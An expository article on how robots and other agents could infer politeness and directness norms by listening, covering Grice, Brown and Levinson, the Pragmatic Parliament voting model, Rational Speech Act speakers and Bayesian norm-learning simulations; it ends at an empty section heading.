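# How agents infer pragmatic norms from what others say

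## What pragmatic norms are and how an agent could learn them by listening

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context shapes what people mean by their words. A pragmatic norm is an expectation, shared by people in a social setting, about how to say things there. For example, a household robot that needs a person to plug it in because its battery is low could say "Plug me in" or "Could you plug me in, please?" These are two of its candidate utterances, the different wordings it could use for one purpose, and it has to pick one.

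Which one is better depends on the social setting, meaning the roles, task and group of people in the situation where the robot speaks. Gervits, Briggs and Scheutz (2017), in *The Pragmatic Parliament*, used this robot as their running example. They asked 42 people online to read descriptions of four scenes and rate, from 0 to 100, how direct, polite and brief the robot should be in each. For a robot taking a child's coat at a fancy reception, politeness averaged 92 and directness 58. For a mine-sweeping robot that needed its superior officer to step aside during a training exercise, directness averaged 85 and politeness 42. For the robot with the low battery, which stood to lose important data, directness averaged 87 and politeness 74. These ratings of imagined scenes by a small sample are weak evidence of how people would react to a real robot. Still, politeness was rated above directness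 at the reception and below it in the exercise, so a robot with one fixed manner of speaking would get one of them wrong.

### Cooperation, face and indirect requests

Many of the standards by which people judge a wording go back to the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that conversation is normally a joint effort, and that each participant expects the others to contribute what the accepted purpose of the talk requires at that moment. He named this the cooperative principle. He sorted the more specific rules under it into four groups of maxims, and gave each group an example from practical work:

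- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, and neither two nor six.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. A cook who is still mixing the ingredients has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth.
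- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

Grice thought some maxims matter more than others. He observed that a man who rambles is criticized less harshly than a man who says something he believes to be false. The maxims can also clash. In one of his examples, a traveller asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France", because the speaker does not know the town and a more informative reply would go beyond his evidence. Grice left "Be polite" outside the four groups, as one of several social maxims that speakers also normally observe.

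Knowing Grice's maxims is also not enough for an agent to know how to talk in a particular setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, applied the maxims to conversational agents and concluded that what satisfies a maxim depends on the context. A journal article has to be precise and support most of its claims with citations, while a school textbook may simplify because it has a different purpose.

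The best-known theory of politeness is that of Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, who built it on a detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. Its central notion is face, the public self-image that a person wants to keep up. A face threat is the degree to which an utterance endangers the hearer's self-image or freedom of action. Requests carry one almost by nature, since they press the hearer to do something. Brown and Levinson proposed that the size of the threat is a sum:

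W = P + D + R

P is the hearer's power over the speaker, D is the social distance between them, and R is how large an imposition the act is. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* gives the example of "Your publication list is not rich", which threatens face more when a student intern says it to the head of department than when the head says it to the intern. The remark and the social distance are the same in both cases, so the whole difference is due to power.

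Brown and Levinson's sum gives a robot good reason to be polite to its superior officer, but the people in the 2017 survey wanted little politeness from it. This result doesn't refute Brown and Levinson, because their sum estimates only how much a blunt wording threatens the hearer. It doesn't determine how much that threat should count against speed and clarity when the officer is standing in the way of a search for mines.

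Speakers can soften a face threat by being indirect, a strategy from Brown and Levinson's theory that *Should robots be polite?* applies to talk between people and robots. An indirect speech act is an utterance whose literal meaning differs from its intended one. In *Indirect speech acts*, Searle (1979) gave the example "I want you to do it", which literally describes the speaker's wishes but which people use as a request. "Could you plug me in?" is also a request, though it literally asks whether the hearer is able to help.

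A request phrased as a question is more polite because its literal reading leaves the hearer some room to decline, at least nominally. It is also less clear because it doesn't quite say what the speaker wants. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts*, following the linguist Jerrold Sadock, explains that "Can you close the window?" may be a real question about ability or a request. Adding "please" at the end removes some of the doubt, and "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request. The loss of clarity is probably slight for such a conventional phrase. It would be larger for a hint such as "My batteries are running low", which a busy nurse could easily take for a status report. Gervits and colleagues mention such hints but leave them out of their demonstration. "Please" is unusual because it makes a request both more polite and clearer, and its only drawback is added length.

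### Weights and speaker models

Directness, brevity, politeness, correctness and informativeness are pragmatic criteria, or standards for ranking candidate utterances. A criterion weight is a number that sets how much one criterion counts when the rankings disagree. A speaker model is a rule that uses these weights to predict which candidate a speaker will choose.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a speaker model with three goals: to convey information, to be kind and to look good. It predicted people's choices of wording in socially delicate situations with high accuracy, and it did better than versions that lacked one or more of the goals. A simpler model, which *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes, has only two parts:

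U = γ × U(informative) + (1 − γ) × U(value)

Here U is how good an utterance is from the speaker's point of view, U(informative) is how well it conveys the truth, and U(value) is how much it pleases the listener. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a poet asks how the poem was, and a friend who found it mediocre answers "It was not bad!" The answer is vague, so it scores low on U(informative), but it is the best choice for a speaker whose γ is low enough, meaning one who also cares enough about the poet's feelings.

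The same arithmetic works for the robot, with directness and politeness as the two parts. Suppose "Plug me in" scores 1 for directness and 0 for politeness, and "Could you plug me in, please?" scores 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.7 on directness and 0.3 on politeness, the blunt wording scores 0.7 overall and the polite one 0.3. If the weights are swapped, the polite wording scores higher. An observer can also use a speaker's wording to infer the weights. If a speaker in this model chose the polite wording, the weight on directness was at most one half, so a single sentence gives the observer a range for the weights but not their exact values.

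### What counts as appropriate

A speaker's weights are useful to a newcomer only if the speaker talks as people there ought to talk. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) explain this "ought" in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. On their account, communities socially construct appropriateness, which guides what individuals do by prescribing some kinds of conduct, dress and speech and ruling out others.

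Pragmatic norms depend on the situation, people's roles and their culture. People talk more quietly indoors, and avoid talking loudly in a cinema during the film. A man may make a critical joke about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily ("yeah your father is the worst") may well have broken a norm. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the role of culture with a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. A traveller stranded in Dallas calls an old college friend there without hesitating. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, where she also has a friend from her student days, she would have hesitated, because she would not know whether an unexpected call was welcome or even polite.

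Machines are in the same position. Leibo and colleagues imagine two apps on one phone, one labelled for tech support and the other for comedy writing, that both run on the same language model. A joke that suits the comedy app would be out of place in the tech support app.

On this account, appropriateness is often arbitrary, so an agent cannot work out the local norms from general principles alone. People usually act on it automatically, and some norms are implicit, meaning the community has no standard way of putting them into words (how close to stand to someone, for instance), so asking people for the rule will not always work. Watching and listening therefore seem a sensible way to learn. But appropriateness can also change quickly, so what an agent has learned may go out of date. Among friends and family, it depends on their shared history, and a stranger who copied their way of talking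 would be too familiar.

Behaviour can count as appropriate without being morally good. Leibo and colleagues give the example of slavery, which involved patterns of behaviour that people at the time considered appropriate. An agent that learns norms by listening learns what the people it hears consider appropriate, whether or not it is morally good.

### The 2017 proposal

Gervits and colleagues briefly suggested in their discussion section how an agent could learn the weights. The agent would first assess the context factors, which are features of a setting that may change the weights. The survey had asked about four of these: potential for harm, time pressure, the authority of the other person, and formality. The agent would then use the context factors to set its weights. It would have to learn how the factors determine the weights, and Gervits and colleagues suggested two ways it could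 do this.

One way an agent can learn pragmatic norms is by passive observation. The agent listens to what other agents say in a given setting. It makes an assumption of appropriateness, taking what it hears to comply with the norms of that setting, though this assumption is open to doubt. It then abduces the weights that the speaker may have been using, which means it infers them as a hypothesis that would explain what it heard. Someone who sees wet streets in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight is reasoning in the same way. Finally, the agent treats these hypotheses as "constraints that in turn govern its own utterance selection in similar social contexts".

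Grice's hearers do something similar. When a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver presumes the reply is relevant and infers that the passer-by thinks the garage may be open. He assumes the passer-by is being cooperative and works out what else must be true. The listening agent instead assumes that what it hears is appropriate and infers the weights from that.

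A weight hypothesis is a set of weights that would explain the observed utterances. Gervits and colleagues wrote of "hypotheses" in the plural, and one remark will usually fit several. In their demonstration, they ran their system, which picks an utterance by a voting method, with six different orderings of directness, brevity and politeness. Three of the six produced "Plug me in", either outright or in a tie with "Plug me in, please". Someone who overheard "Plug me in" could not tell which of the three orderings had produced it, even if they knew exactly how the system worked.

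Their other route is explicit feedback. The robot says something, and the person answers "That was rude!" The robot then gives politeness more weight in that context. Gervits and colleagues added that facial expression, body language or signs of emotion could serve as subtler feedback. A rebuke of this kind is a sanction, a response that penalises a breach of a norm. (Leibo and colleagues use the word for signs of approval as well.)

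An agent can learn from feedback which criterion it got wrong and in which direction to correct it. But it has to speak first, and to learn from a rebuke it has to offend somebody. An agent that only observes can learn from every conversation within earshot without offending anyone, but nobody tells it why the speakers chose their words.

In practice the two routes overlap. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people could teach a machine by sanctioning one another in front of it, and an agent that only listens would pick up these rebukes along with everything else. Some would be easy to miss. In one of Grice's examples, a guest at a genteel tea party calls a woman an old bag. After an appalled silence, someone remarks on how delightful the weather has been. Nobody calls the insult rude, and an agent that took every remark at the party as a model of good manners would learn the wrong thing from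 the guest.

Gervits and colleagues proposed passive observation and did not implement it. The initial weights in their paper came from the survey, and they left the learning of weights through natural interaction to future work. Spelled out in full, with the preparation it needs, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the pragmatic criteria and a speaker model that combines them.
2. Listen to what others say, and note the social setting.
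3. Assume that what they say is appropriate there.
4. Infer which criterion weights would explain their choice of those words over the other candidates.
5. Before speaking, judge whether the present setting is similar enough to the observed one.
6. If it is, choose an utterance that fits the inferred weights.

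## Defining the criteria and the rule that combines them

Suppose a hospital porter asks a nurse, "Could you open the door, please?" A listener could explain the request in three ways: politeness carries a high weight on that ward, the porter doesn't care about politeness and says "please" out of habit, or the porter is trying to be rude and failing. Hearing a thousand more requests like this one would not rule out any of these explanations.

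Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They described a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward, even if only by ignoring the reward. Here the criterion weights correspond to the reward and the speaker model to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so listening for longer does not help.

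Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. For example, the person might want nothing and act by rote, want exactly what they do, or hate exactly what they do and always pick the worst option. A realistic account of someone's aims and biases takes longer to write down than these. An opposite account, in which the courteous porter loves rudeness and reliably fails at it, is about as long as the realistic one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since how simple an explanation is depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they choose, which observation alone cannot supply.

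A speaker model is an assumption of this kind. Two speaker models are precise enough to calculate with: the Pragmatic Parliament, a voting system from Gervits and colleagues, and the Rational Speech Act speaker from cognitive science.

### The criteria as formulas

Gervits and colleagues built their system into DIARC, a software architecture for robots. DIARC represents an utterance by its type (an instruction or a yes-no question, for example), its speaker, its addressee, its content and a set of modifiers such as "please". Pragmatic rules then attach three things to the utterance in its context: the beliefs it conveys literally, the beliefs the speaker intends it to convey, and a number θ (theta) for its face threat. Five formulas turn these into scores:

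- Correctness = −(number of intended beliefs that the robot's own beliefs do not support)
- Informativeness = number of intended beliefs
- Directness = 1 if the literal and intended beliefs are the same, otherwise 0
- Politeness = −θ
- Modifier-brevity = −(number of modifiers)

"Plug me into the socket by the door" conveys more than "Plug me in", so it scores higher on informativeness. The longer request scores lower on correctness if the robot has no reason to believe there is a socket by the door. On directness, "Plug me in" scores 1 and "Could you plug me in?" scores 0.

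The brevity formula is a stopgap that counts only modifiers, so it rates "Could you plug me in?" and "Plug me in" as equally brief, even though the first is two words longer. Gervits and colleagues would have preferred to count phonemes or measure speaking time, but they had not yet connected the system to the component that produces speech.

The system uses each formula only to rank the candidates, with ties allowed, and then discards the scores. The low-battery case has four main candidates: "Could you plug me in, please?", "Could you plug me in?", "Plug me in, please" and "Plug me in". Directness ranks the two commands above the two questions. Brevity ranks the two sentences without "please" above the two with it. For politeness, Gervits and colleagues stipulated a ranking by face threat, which matches the order listed here, from most to least polite.

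### Turning rankings into votes

The weights are whole numbers, and the system counts each criterion's ranking as many times as its weight, as if that many voters had handed in the same ballot. With weights d for directness, b for brevity and p for politeness, the four candidates meet in six pairwise contests:

| Contest | Votes for the one named first | Votes for the other |
|---|---|---|
| "Plug me in" against "Plug me in, please" | b | p |
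| "Plug me in" against "Could you plug me in?" | d | p |
| "Plug me in" against "Could you plug me in, please?" | d + b | p |
| "Plug me in, please" against "Could you plug me in?" | d | b + p |
| "Plug me in, please" against "Could you plug me in, please?" | d | p |
| "Could you plug me in?" against "Could you plug me in, please?" | b | p |

In the top row, for example, both sentences are commands, so directness ranks them equally and its votes do not affect the comparison. The same is true of correctness and informativeness in every row, because all four candidates are equally correct and informative. Gervits and colleagues gave those two criteria the highest weights, but a ballot that ranks all the alternatives equally cannot change the result, whatever its weight.

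If directness outweighs brevity and brevity outweighs politeness, "Plug me in" wins every comparison. Some other weights produce a cycle, such as 5 for politeness, 4 for brevity and 3 for directness. With these weights, "Could you plug me in, please?" beats "Could you plug me in?" by 5 to 4, and "Could you plug me in?" beats "Plug me in" by 5 to 3. But "Plug me in" beats "Could you plug me in, please?" by 7 to 5, because directness and brevity both favour it.

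The system resolves such cycles with a voting method that *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes in full. More than 200 organizations use it, including the Debian software project. The method compares chains of victories as well as single contests. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and a victory's strength can be measured by its margin. In the example, a chain leads from "Could you plug me in?" through "Plug me in" to "Could you plug me in, please?", with a margin of 2 at each step. In the opposite direction there is only the direct victory, with a margin of 1. "Could you plug me in?" therefore ranks above the version with "please", despite losing to it head to head. It also ranks above the two commands, so it wins. Schulze proved that comparing the strongest chains never produces a cycle, so there is always at least one winner, though there may be several.

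### Recomputing the published results

Gervits and colleagues printed the system's output for six orderings of the weights. Anyone can check these by hand from the six contests:

| Ordering | Printed output | Output from the stated definitions |
|---|---|---|
| d > b > p | "Plug me in" | The same |
| d > p = b | Tie: "Plug me in" and "Plug me in, please" | The same if d is at least b + p; otherwise "Plug me in" alone |
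| b > p > d | "Could you plug me in?" | The same |
| p > b > d | "Could you plug me in, please?" | The same if p is large enough; b + d always suffices |
| d = p = b | Tie: "Plug me in" and "Plug me in, please" | Tie: "Plug me in" and "Could you plug me in?" |
| p > d = b | "Could you plug me in, please?" | The same if p is large enough; b + d always suffices |

The equal-weights row is wrong under the stated definitions. If each criterion has one vote, "Plug me in" ties with "Plug me in, please" and "Could you plug me in?", and beats "Could you plug me in, please?" by 2 to 1. "Could you plug me in?" also ties with "Could you plug me in, please?" and beats "Plug me in, please" by 2 to 1. "Plug me in" and "Could you plug me in?" are therefore unbeaten, while the other two candidates lose once each. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types* (2026) proves that an unbeaten candidate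 is always a winner under the Schulze method, and the same argument excludes any candidate that an unbeaten one defeats. This rules out "Plug me in, please", which loses to "Could you plug me in?"

The printed tie is most likely an error in one row of the table. The four-candidate version leaves out two of the original six sentences, "I would like you to plug me in" with and without "please", for which Gervits and colleagues gave no face-threat values. Wherever those two fall in the order of politeness, "Plug me in, please" still cannot win at equal weights. Counting words instead of modifiers does produce the tie, but then "Could you plug me in?" could never win on its own, and the table shows it winning when brevity comes first. With the stated definitions and the smallest whole-number weights that fit each ordering (3, 2 and 1, for instance), the other five rows come out as printed.

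The correction changes what the robot might say. A tie between "Plug me in" and "Plug me in, please" would leave the robot choosing between two commands, but the definitions leave it choosing between a command and a question.

The conditions in the table also matter because Gervits and colleagues reported orderings, and an ordering does not always determine the winner. For example, the weights 5 for politeness, 4 for brevity and 3 for directness select "Could you plug me in?" where the table has the version with "please". The winner can also depend on how one measures a link. With p = 9, b = 6 and d = 4, measuring by margin selects the question with "please". Schulze's alternative of "winning votes", which measures a link first by the number of votes the winner of a contest received, selects the question without it. Gervits and colleagues did not specify which measure they used.

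### Where the initial weights came from

The survey of 42 people supplied the orderings for four scenes. The participants, all with US postal codes, each received a dollar. Gervits and colleagues then tested which criteria differed significantly within each scene, and treated those that did not as equal.

For the mine-sweeping robot, brevity averaged 77, significantly below directness and significantly above politeness. This gave the ordering d > b > p and the output "Move out of the way". At the reception, brevity averaged 56, about the same as directness, and politeness was well above both. This gave p > d = b and the output "Could you hand me your coat, please". In an elder-care scene, a robot asked a nurse for a sick patient's medication. Directness averaged 89, politeness 71 and brevity 62, with no significant difference between the last two. This gave d > p = b and a tie between "Hand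 me the red pills" and "Hand me the red pills, please".

The low-battery scene didn't fit the procedure. Directness was significantly higher than politeness, but brevity did not differ significantly from either, and no ordering can make brevity equal to both when they are unequal. Gervits and colleagues set all three weights equal, which discarded the one significant difference they found. If they had kept directness above politeness at about the observed levels, with brevity anywhere between the two, "Plug me in" would have won outright.

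The lack of a significant difference among 42 people is poor evidence that two weights are equal. Using the average ratings as weights for the pills breaks the tie. The contests then form a cycle in which "Hand me the red pills, please" beats the plain command by 9, the plain command beats "Could you hand me the red pills?" by 18, and the question beats the command with "please" by 44. The Schulze method selects "Hand me the red pills" alone. But it may not be right to count a rating of 89 for directness as 89 votes, since people may use the three scales differently.

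The participants rated criteria and did not choose between sentences. Their ratings gave the system a starting point but could not show whether people would have wanted the sentences it produced.

### The Rational Speech Act speaker

The Rational Speech Act framework, or RSA, treats speaking and listening as reasoning about another person. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the basic speaker as:

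P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u; s)), where U(u; s) = log P(s | u) − C(u)

P(u | s) is the probability that a speaker who wants to convey the state of affairs s will choose the utterance u. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. P(s | u) is the probability that a listener who takes words literally will infer s from u, and C(u) is a penalty for using the utterance, based for example on its length. The number α (alpha) sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance.

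Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to single out the blue circle with one word. "Circle" identifies it with certainty, but a listener who hears "blue" has an even chance of picking the wrong object. If both words take the same effort and α is 1, the speaker says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. Raising α to 4 makes the odds 16 to 1 in favor of "circle". This corresponds closely to Grice's maxims, since the speaker avoids falsehood, prefers the more informative word and saves effort.

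Yoon and colleagues extended this speaker to cover politeness:

U(total) = ω(inf) × U(inf) + ω(soc) × U(soc) + ω(pres) × U(pres) − C

The three ω (omega) values are the weights. In the running example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann's true opinion is a number of hearts from zero to three.

- U(inf), the informational term, is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will guess Ann's true opinion from what she says.
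- U(soc), the social term, is the number of hearts Bob will expect his poem to deserve once he has heard her. It does not depend on the truth, so "amazing" always scores best.
- U(pres), the presentational term, is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will credit Ann with the mixture of honesty and kindness she wants to project.

The presentational term needs an extra layer of reasoning. Ann imagines Bob wondering whether she was just being nice. "It was terrible" makes her look honest and "It was amazing" makes her look kind, but "It wasn't terrible" suggests that she cares about both. The Bob she imagines interprets her words by assuming a simpler speaker, who has only the informational and social goals.

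To test the model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States twelve scenarios each, one for each combination of the speaker's true opinion (four options) and goal (to be informative, to be kind, or to be both). Participants built the speaker's answer by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another. Yoon and colleagues had registered their predictions and analyses in advance.

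In line with the main prediction, participants told to be both kind and informative about a poor performance used more negated phrases than those told only to inform or only to be kind. The full model accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the choices, but a version without the social term reached 96 per cent. High figures were easy to reach because nobody picked certain answers in certain situations, and any sensible model gets those right. Yoon and colleagues therefore relied on a comparison that penalizes models for flexibility. By that measure, the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version. It was also the only version to reproduce the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when describing a truly bad performance.

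The fitted weights are harder to interpret because each has meaning only within a particular speaker model. When participants had to be kind, the full model put 0.25 on information, 0.31 on the social term and 0.44 on presentation. Without the presentational term, the same answers gave 0.39 on information and 0.61 on the social term, so the apparent weight on kindness nearly doubled. An observer who leaves out a goal that people have will attribute its influence to the other goals.

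The experiment also differs from the robot's situation. Yoon and colleagues studied feedback on people's work and left open whether the same goals could explain polite indirect questions. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) uses a version of the model with informativity, conciseness and kindness, which is closer to the robot's criteria, but applies it to how people interpret phrases such as "very helpful". Neither study fits the model to requests.

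### Ranks against numbers

The Pragmatic Parliament only ranks the candidate utterances, so it doesn't have to compare the size of a difference in politeness with the size of a difference in informativeness. Gervits and colleagues asked what such a comparison would mean, and a weighted sum requires one. In Yoon and colleagues' model, the informational term is a log-probability and the social term is a number of hearts, so the weights also have to convert between the two units. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted the model to chatbots using one to five stars instead of zero to three hearts. Their scale has four steps from worst to best instead of three, so a social weight of 0.3 does not mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

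The robot example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the robot chooses by the exponential rule, with α and all three weights equal to 1. The formulas above give the scores for directness and brevity, and the politeness scores are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, from the least to the most polite sentence. "Plug me in" then has a total score of 1 and is the most likely choice, at about 38 per cent, followed by "Could you plug me in?" at 28 per cent. Doubling the politeness scores keeps the sentences in the same order of politeness, so the vote would not change, but under the exponential rule "Could you plug me in?" becomes the most likely choice, at 34 per cent, and "Plug me in" falls to 24 per cent.

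Ranks hide how large a difference is. A slightly brusque wording and a deeply insulting one are penalised equally if they occupy the same place in the order. The Schulze method makes this worse because it is majoritarian, so criteria that together hold just over half of the votes can override the rest. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the Habermas machine, an AI system that uses the Schulze method to choose among statements it has drafted for a group of people. In the paper's example, the system has drafted 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable, a slight majority in favour of the insult is enough for it to win. This result follows from a property called independence of clones. The property is often useful, since a generator that produces ten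 near-identical polite requests should not sway the vote just by producing so many. Chooi and colleagues add that the property holds only for exact clones, which every voter treats alike.

A robot with a strong norm against insults would need either a very large weight on politeness or a filter before the vote. It also cannot give politeness a negative weight, since each weight is a whole number of ballots. Gervits and colleagues mention that a designer may want an impolite robot for entertainment. Their system would need a separate criterion that ranks ruder sentences higher. The ban on negative weights is useful to an observer because it rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's lover of rudeness from the start.

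Ties are common in the Parliament because its criteria are coarse. Directness has two levels, and so does brevity in the four-candidate case. When candidates tie, the system needs another rule to pick one sentence. A weighted sum can also produce ties, but they are rare when scores are finely graded, and the speaker chooses the tied options equally often. A weighted sum cannot produce cycles because it gives each candidate a single number.

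### Computing cost and noisy speakers

The vote takes a computer little time. Once the system has counted the contests, the work grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so four candidates take 24 steps and a hundred take just under a million. Gervits and colleagues contrasted this with Bayesian models of pragmatics, which they considered confined to small domains. The exponential rule is also quick if someone supplies the scores, since it needs only one sum per candidate. The informational term takes longer because the speaker has to simulate a listener weighing every possible state of the world, and in Yoon and colleagues' model that listener also considers the speaker's motives. Scontras and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the speaker samples one possible state instead of considering them all.

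Both approaches also need a list of candidates. Yoon and colleagues used eight, but acknowledged that real speakers have a potentially infinite number to choose from. Newer work generates the alternatives as it goes. For example, one variant in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning* (2026) produces an open-ended set of interpretations, then uses a majority vote to match them to the four answers the experiment allowed.

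For an agent learning from other people's speech, the biggest difference between the models is how they handle mistakes. The Parliament is deterministic apart from ties. If the weights select "Plug me in", the model gives every other sentence a probability of zero, so one careless "please" would rule out the true weights. The RSA speaker gives every candidate some probability, so a slip is only weak evidence. One could add noise to the Parliament too, for instance by letting the speaker pick a random candidate one time in twenty, but Gervits and colleagues did not.

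Real speakers need some allowance for error. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank note that people speak under time pressure and that much evidence shows they are egocentric, error-prone and attached to idiosyncratic phrases. RSA assumes that listeners treat speakers as roughly rational, but Goodman and Frank say that how rational speakers actually are is a separate question.

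RSA's noise, however, treats bad choices as accidents that become rarer the worse they are. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated errors of the same kind mislead a method that assumes random ones. A porter who says "please" by reflex would look, after enough sentences, like someone who values politeness highly. Scontras and colleagues offer a partial remedy, multiplying each utterance's probability by its salience, meaning how easily it comes to mind. A habitual phrase can then be frequent without being highly valued. But the observer has to know what comes easily to the porter, and cannot learn this from the porter's sentences on the ward alone.

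## Deciding which utterances count as appropriate

A speaker model predicts what one person will say, given that person's weights. A newcomer needs to learn the weights that people in the setting expect of one another, but not everyone it overhears is a good guide to them. On a hospital ward, it might hear a nurse ask a colleague for a chart, a consultant snap at a junior doctor, a delirious patient swear at both of them, and two porters trade insults because they are friends.

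An observer that makes the appropriateness assumption treats all of these remarks as examples of how to talk on the ward. It could instead leave some out, give some less weight, or treat some as examples of how not to talk. Gervits and colleagues wrote only that the assumption "could be made", and did not discuss when it would be safe.

### What the assumption saves

An observer who assumes that everyone knows the norms and follows them can learn without feedback, and needs to track only one set of beliefs for the whole group. Without that assumption, a careful observer would have to work out what each speaker believes about the norms. A nurse who started yesterday may be guessing at them too, so the observer would have to estimate what she thinks they are and how sure she is. *Reading the Room* (2026) gives a language model part of this task by having it, as a newcomer, infer what each member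 of a group believes a hidden conversational norm to be and whether that member is enforcing it.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built this shortcut into simulated agents, and their work is the closest formal version of the 2017 proposal. Their agents live in a small game world where they pick apples, clean a river and pay each other. A norm there is a rule such as "if you are a cleaner and more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, clean it". Each agent assumes that the others plan their actions to comply with the norms, and that they know for certain what the norms are. It then updates its belief in each candidate norm by Bayes' rule:

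P(new)(ν) ∝ π(a | s, ν) × P(old)(ν)

Here ν (nu) is a candidate norm, and P(old) and P(new) are the agent's belief in it before and after watching the others. The term π(a | s, ν) is the probability that the others would take the actions a in the situation s if ν were in force. It comes from a second rule:

π(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the reward an agent can expect after the action, minus any penalty for breaking ν. The probability of choosing an action has the same exponential form as the RSA speaker's, so agents usually choose the best action and seldom break a norm. A listening agent needs the same calculation, with utterances in place of actions and weight hypotheses in place of norms.

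Each candidate norm started with a probability of 0.05 in the simulations, and in the main simulation the learner obeyed a norm once its probability reached 0.95. The odds therefore had to move from 19 to 1 against the norm to 19 to 1 in its favour, a factor of 361. If every observed action were twice as likely with the norm as without it, nine observations would be enough.

The 68 candidate norms can form about 300 billion billion different sets. Oldenburg and Tan avoided going through every set by updating each norm as if it were the only one.

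### What the simulated agents learned

In the main simulation, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps, with no sanctions. In that time the newcomer became confident of most of the norms, whereas earlier methods that learn habits from reward and punishment needed millions of steps.

By the end, the newcomer had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real. That share was 6 per cent when the experienced agents followed just one norm. One cause was the shortcut of updating each norm separately, which let the newcomer accept several overlapping versions of the same rule. Another was that agents avoided some situations for reasons unrelated to norms. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone walk about when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, and concluded that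 walking about then was forbidden. Similarly, an agent that has never seen an emergency on a ward might conclude that shouting "Fire!" there is forbidden.

The newcomer also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaners, but they had to run after the cleaners to do so and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 0.4, because it could not tell a duty that people fail to carry out from one that doesn't exist.

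Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms can persist as agents die and novices replace them, using simulations of six agents with limited lifespans. If enough agents follow a norm, novices can learn it by watching and later serve as examples to others. A prohibition on picking too many apples persisted this way, even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out, and lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably prevent this. Each obligation applied to one role, so a novice had only one other agent to learn it from. Agents also tried out uncertain norms for ten steps at a time and sometimes abandoned a duty halfway, which gave the others less evidence that it existed.

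The self-sustaining effect therefore depends on how often newcomers see a norm in use. If speech works the same way, everyday courtesies should survive this kind of learning better than rarely used norms, such as how to break bad news to a family.

In a last simulation, three agents started with no norms but came to agree on some, because each treated the others' experiments as if they followed existing norms. Many of the norms they agreed on were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. Robots that learned norms mostly from other robots would also risk adopting pointless ones.

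### Whether people infer norms this way

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested a similar account on 200 people in the United States. Participants read two illustrated stories. In one, Casey sees Bailey leave a tray on the table after a meal in a restaurant. In the other, Darcy sees Avery drop a piece of crumpled paper in the street. The witness then either objects or says nothing.

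Some participants estimated how likely it was that a norm existed, what the characters wanted, and how they would act with and without the norm. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several models and compared the results with the conclusions that other participants drew from the characters' behaviour. The model they favoured, in which norms affect both what people want and what they do, had an average correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements over the two stories. A breach made participants less sure that a norm existed, and a rebuke from the witness made them surer again.

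The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Many participants were certain of the norms before anyone in the story had acted, so seeing someone comply could hardly raise their confidence. In the tray story, a model in which only desires influence actions did as well as the favoured model, with both at 0.944. The difference was clearer in the littering story, where the favoured model scored 0.934 and the desire-only model 0.772.

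A listener can still use the idea behind the models, which is that desires belong to individuals while norms are shared by everyone in the setting. One porter who says "please" may just like saying it. If twelve porters who have little else in common all say it, a norm explains this better than twelve separate preferences do.

Both studies were about actions, such as cleaning a river or returning a tray. Neither asked anyone to infer a norm from a speaker's choice between two wordings. Inferring norms from wordings is probably harder, because anyone can see whether a tray is still on the table, but whether a remark breaks a norm can depend on what the speaker meant by it.

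### Speakers a newcomer should not copy

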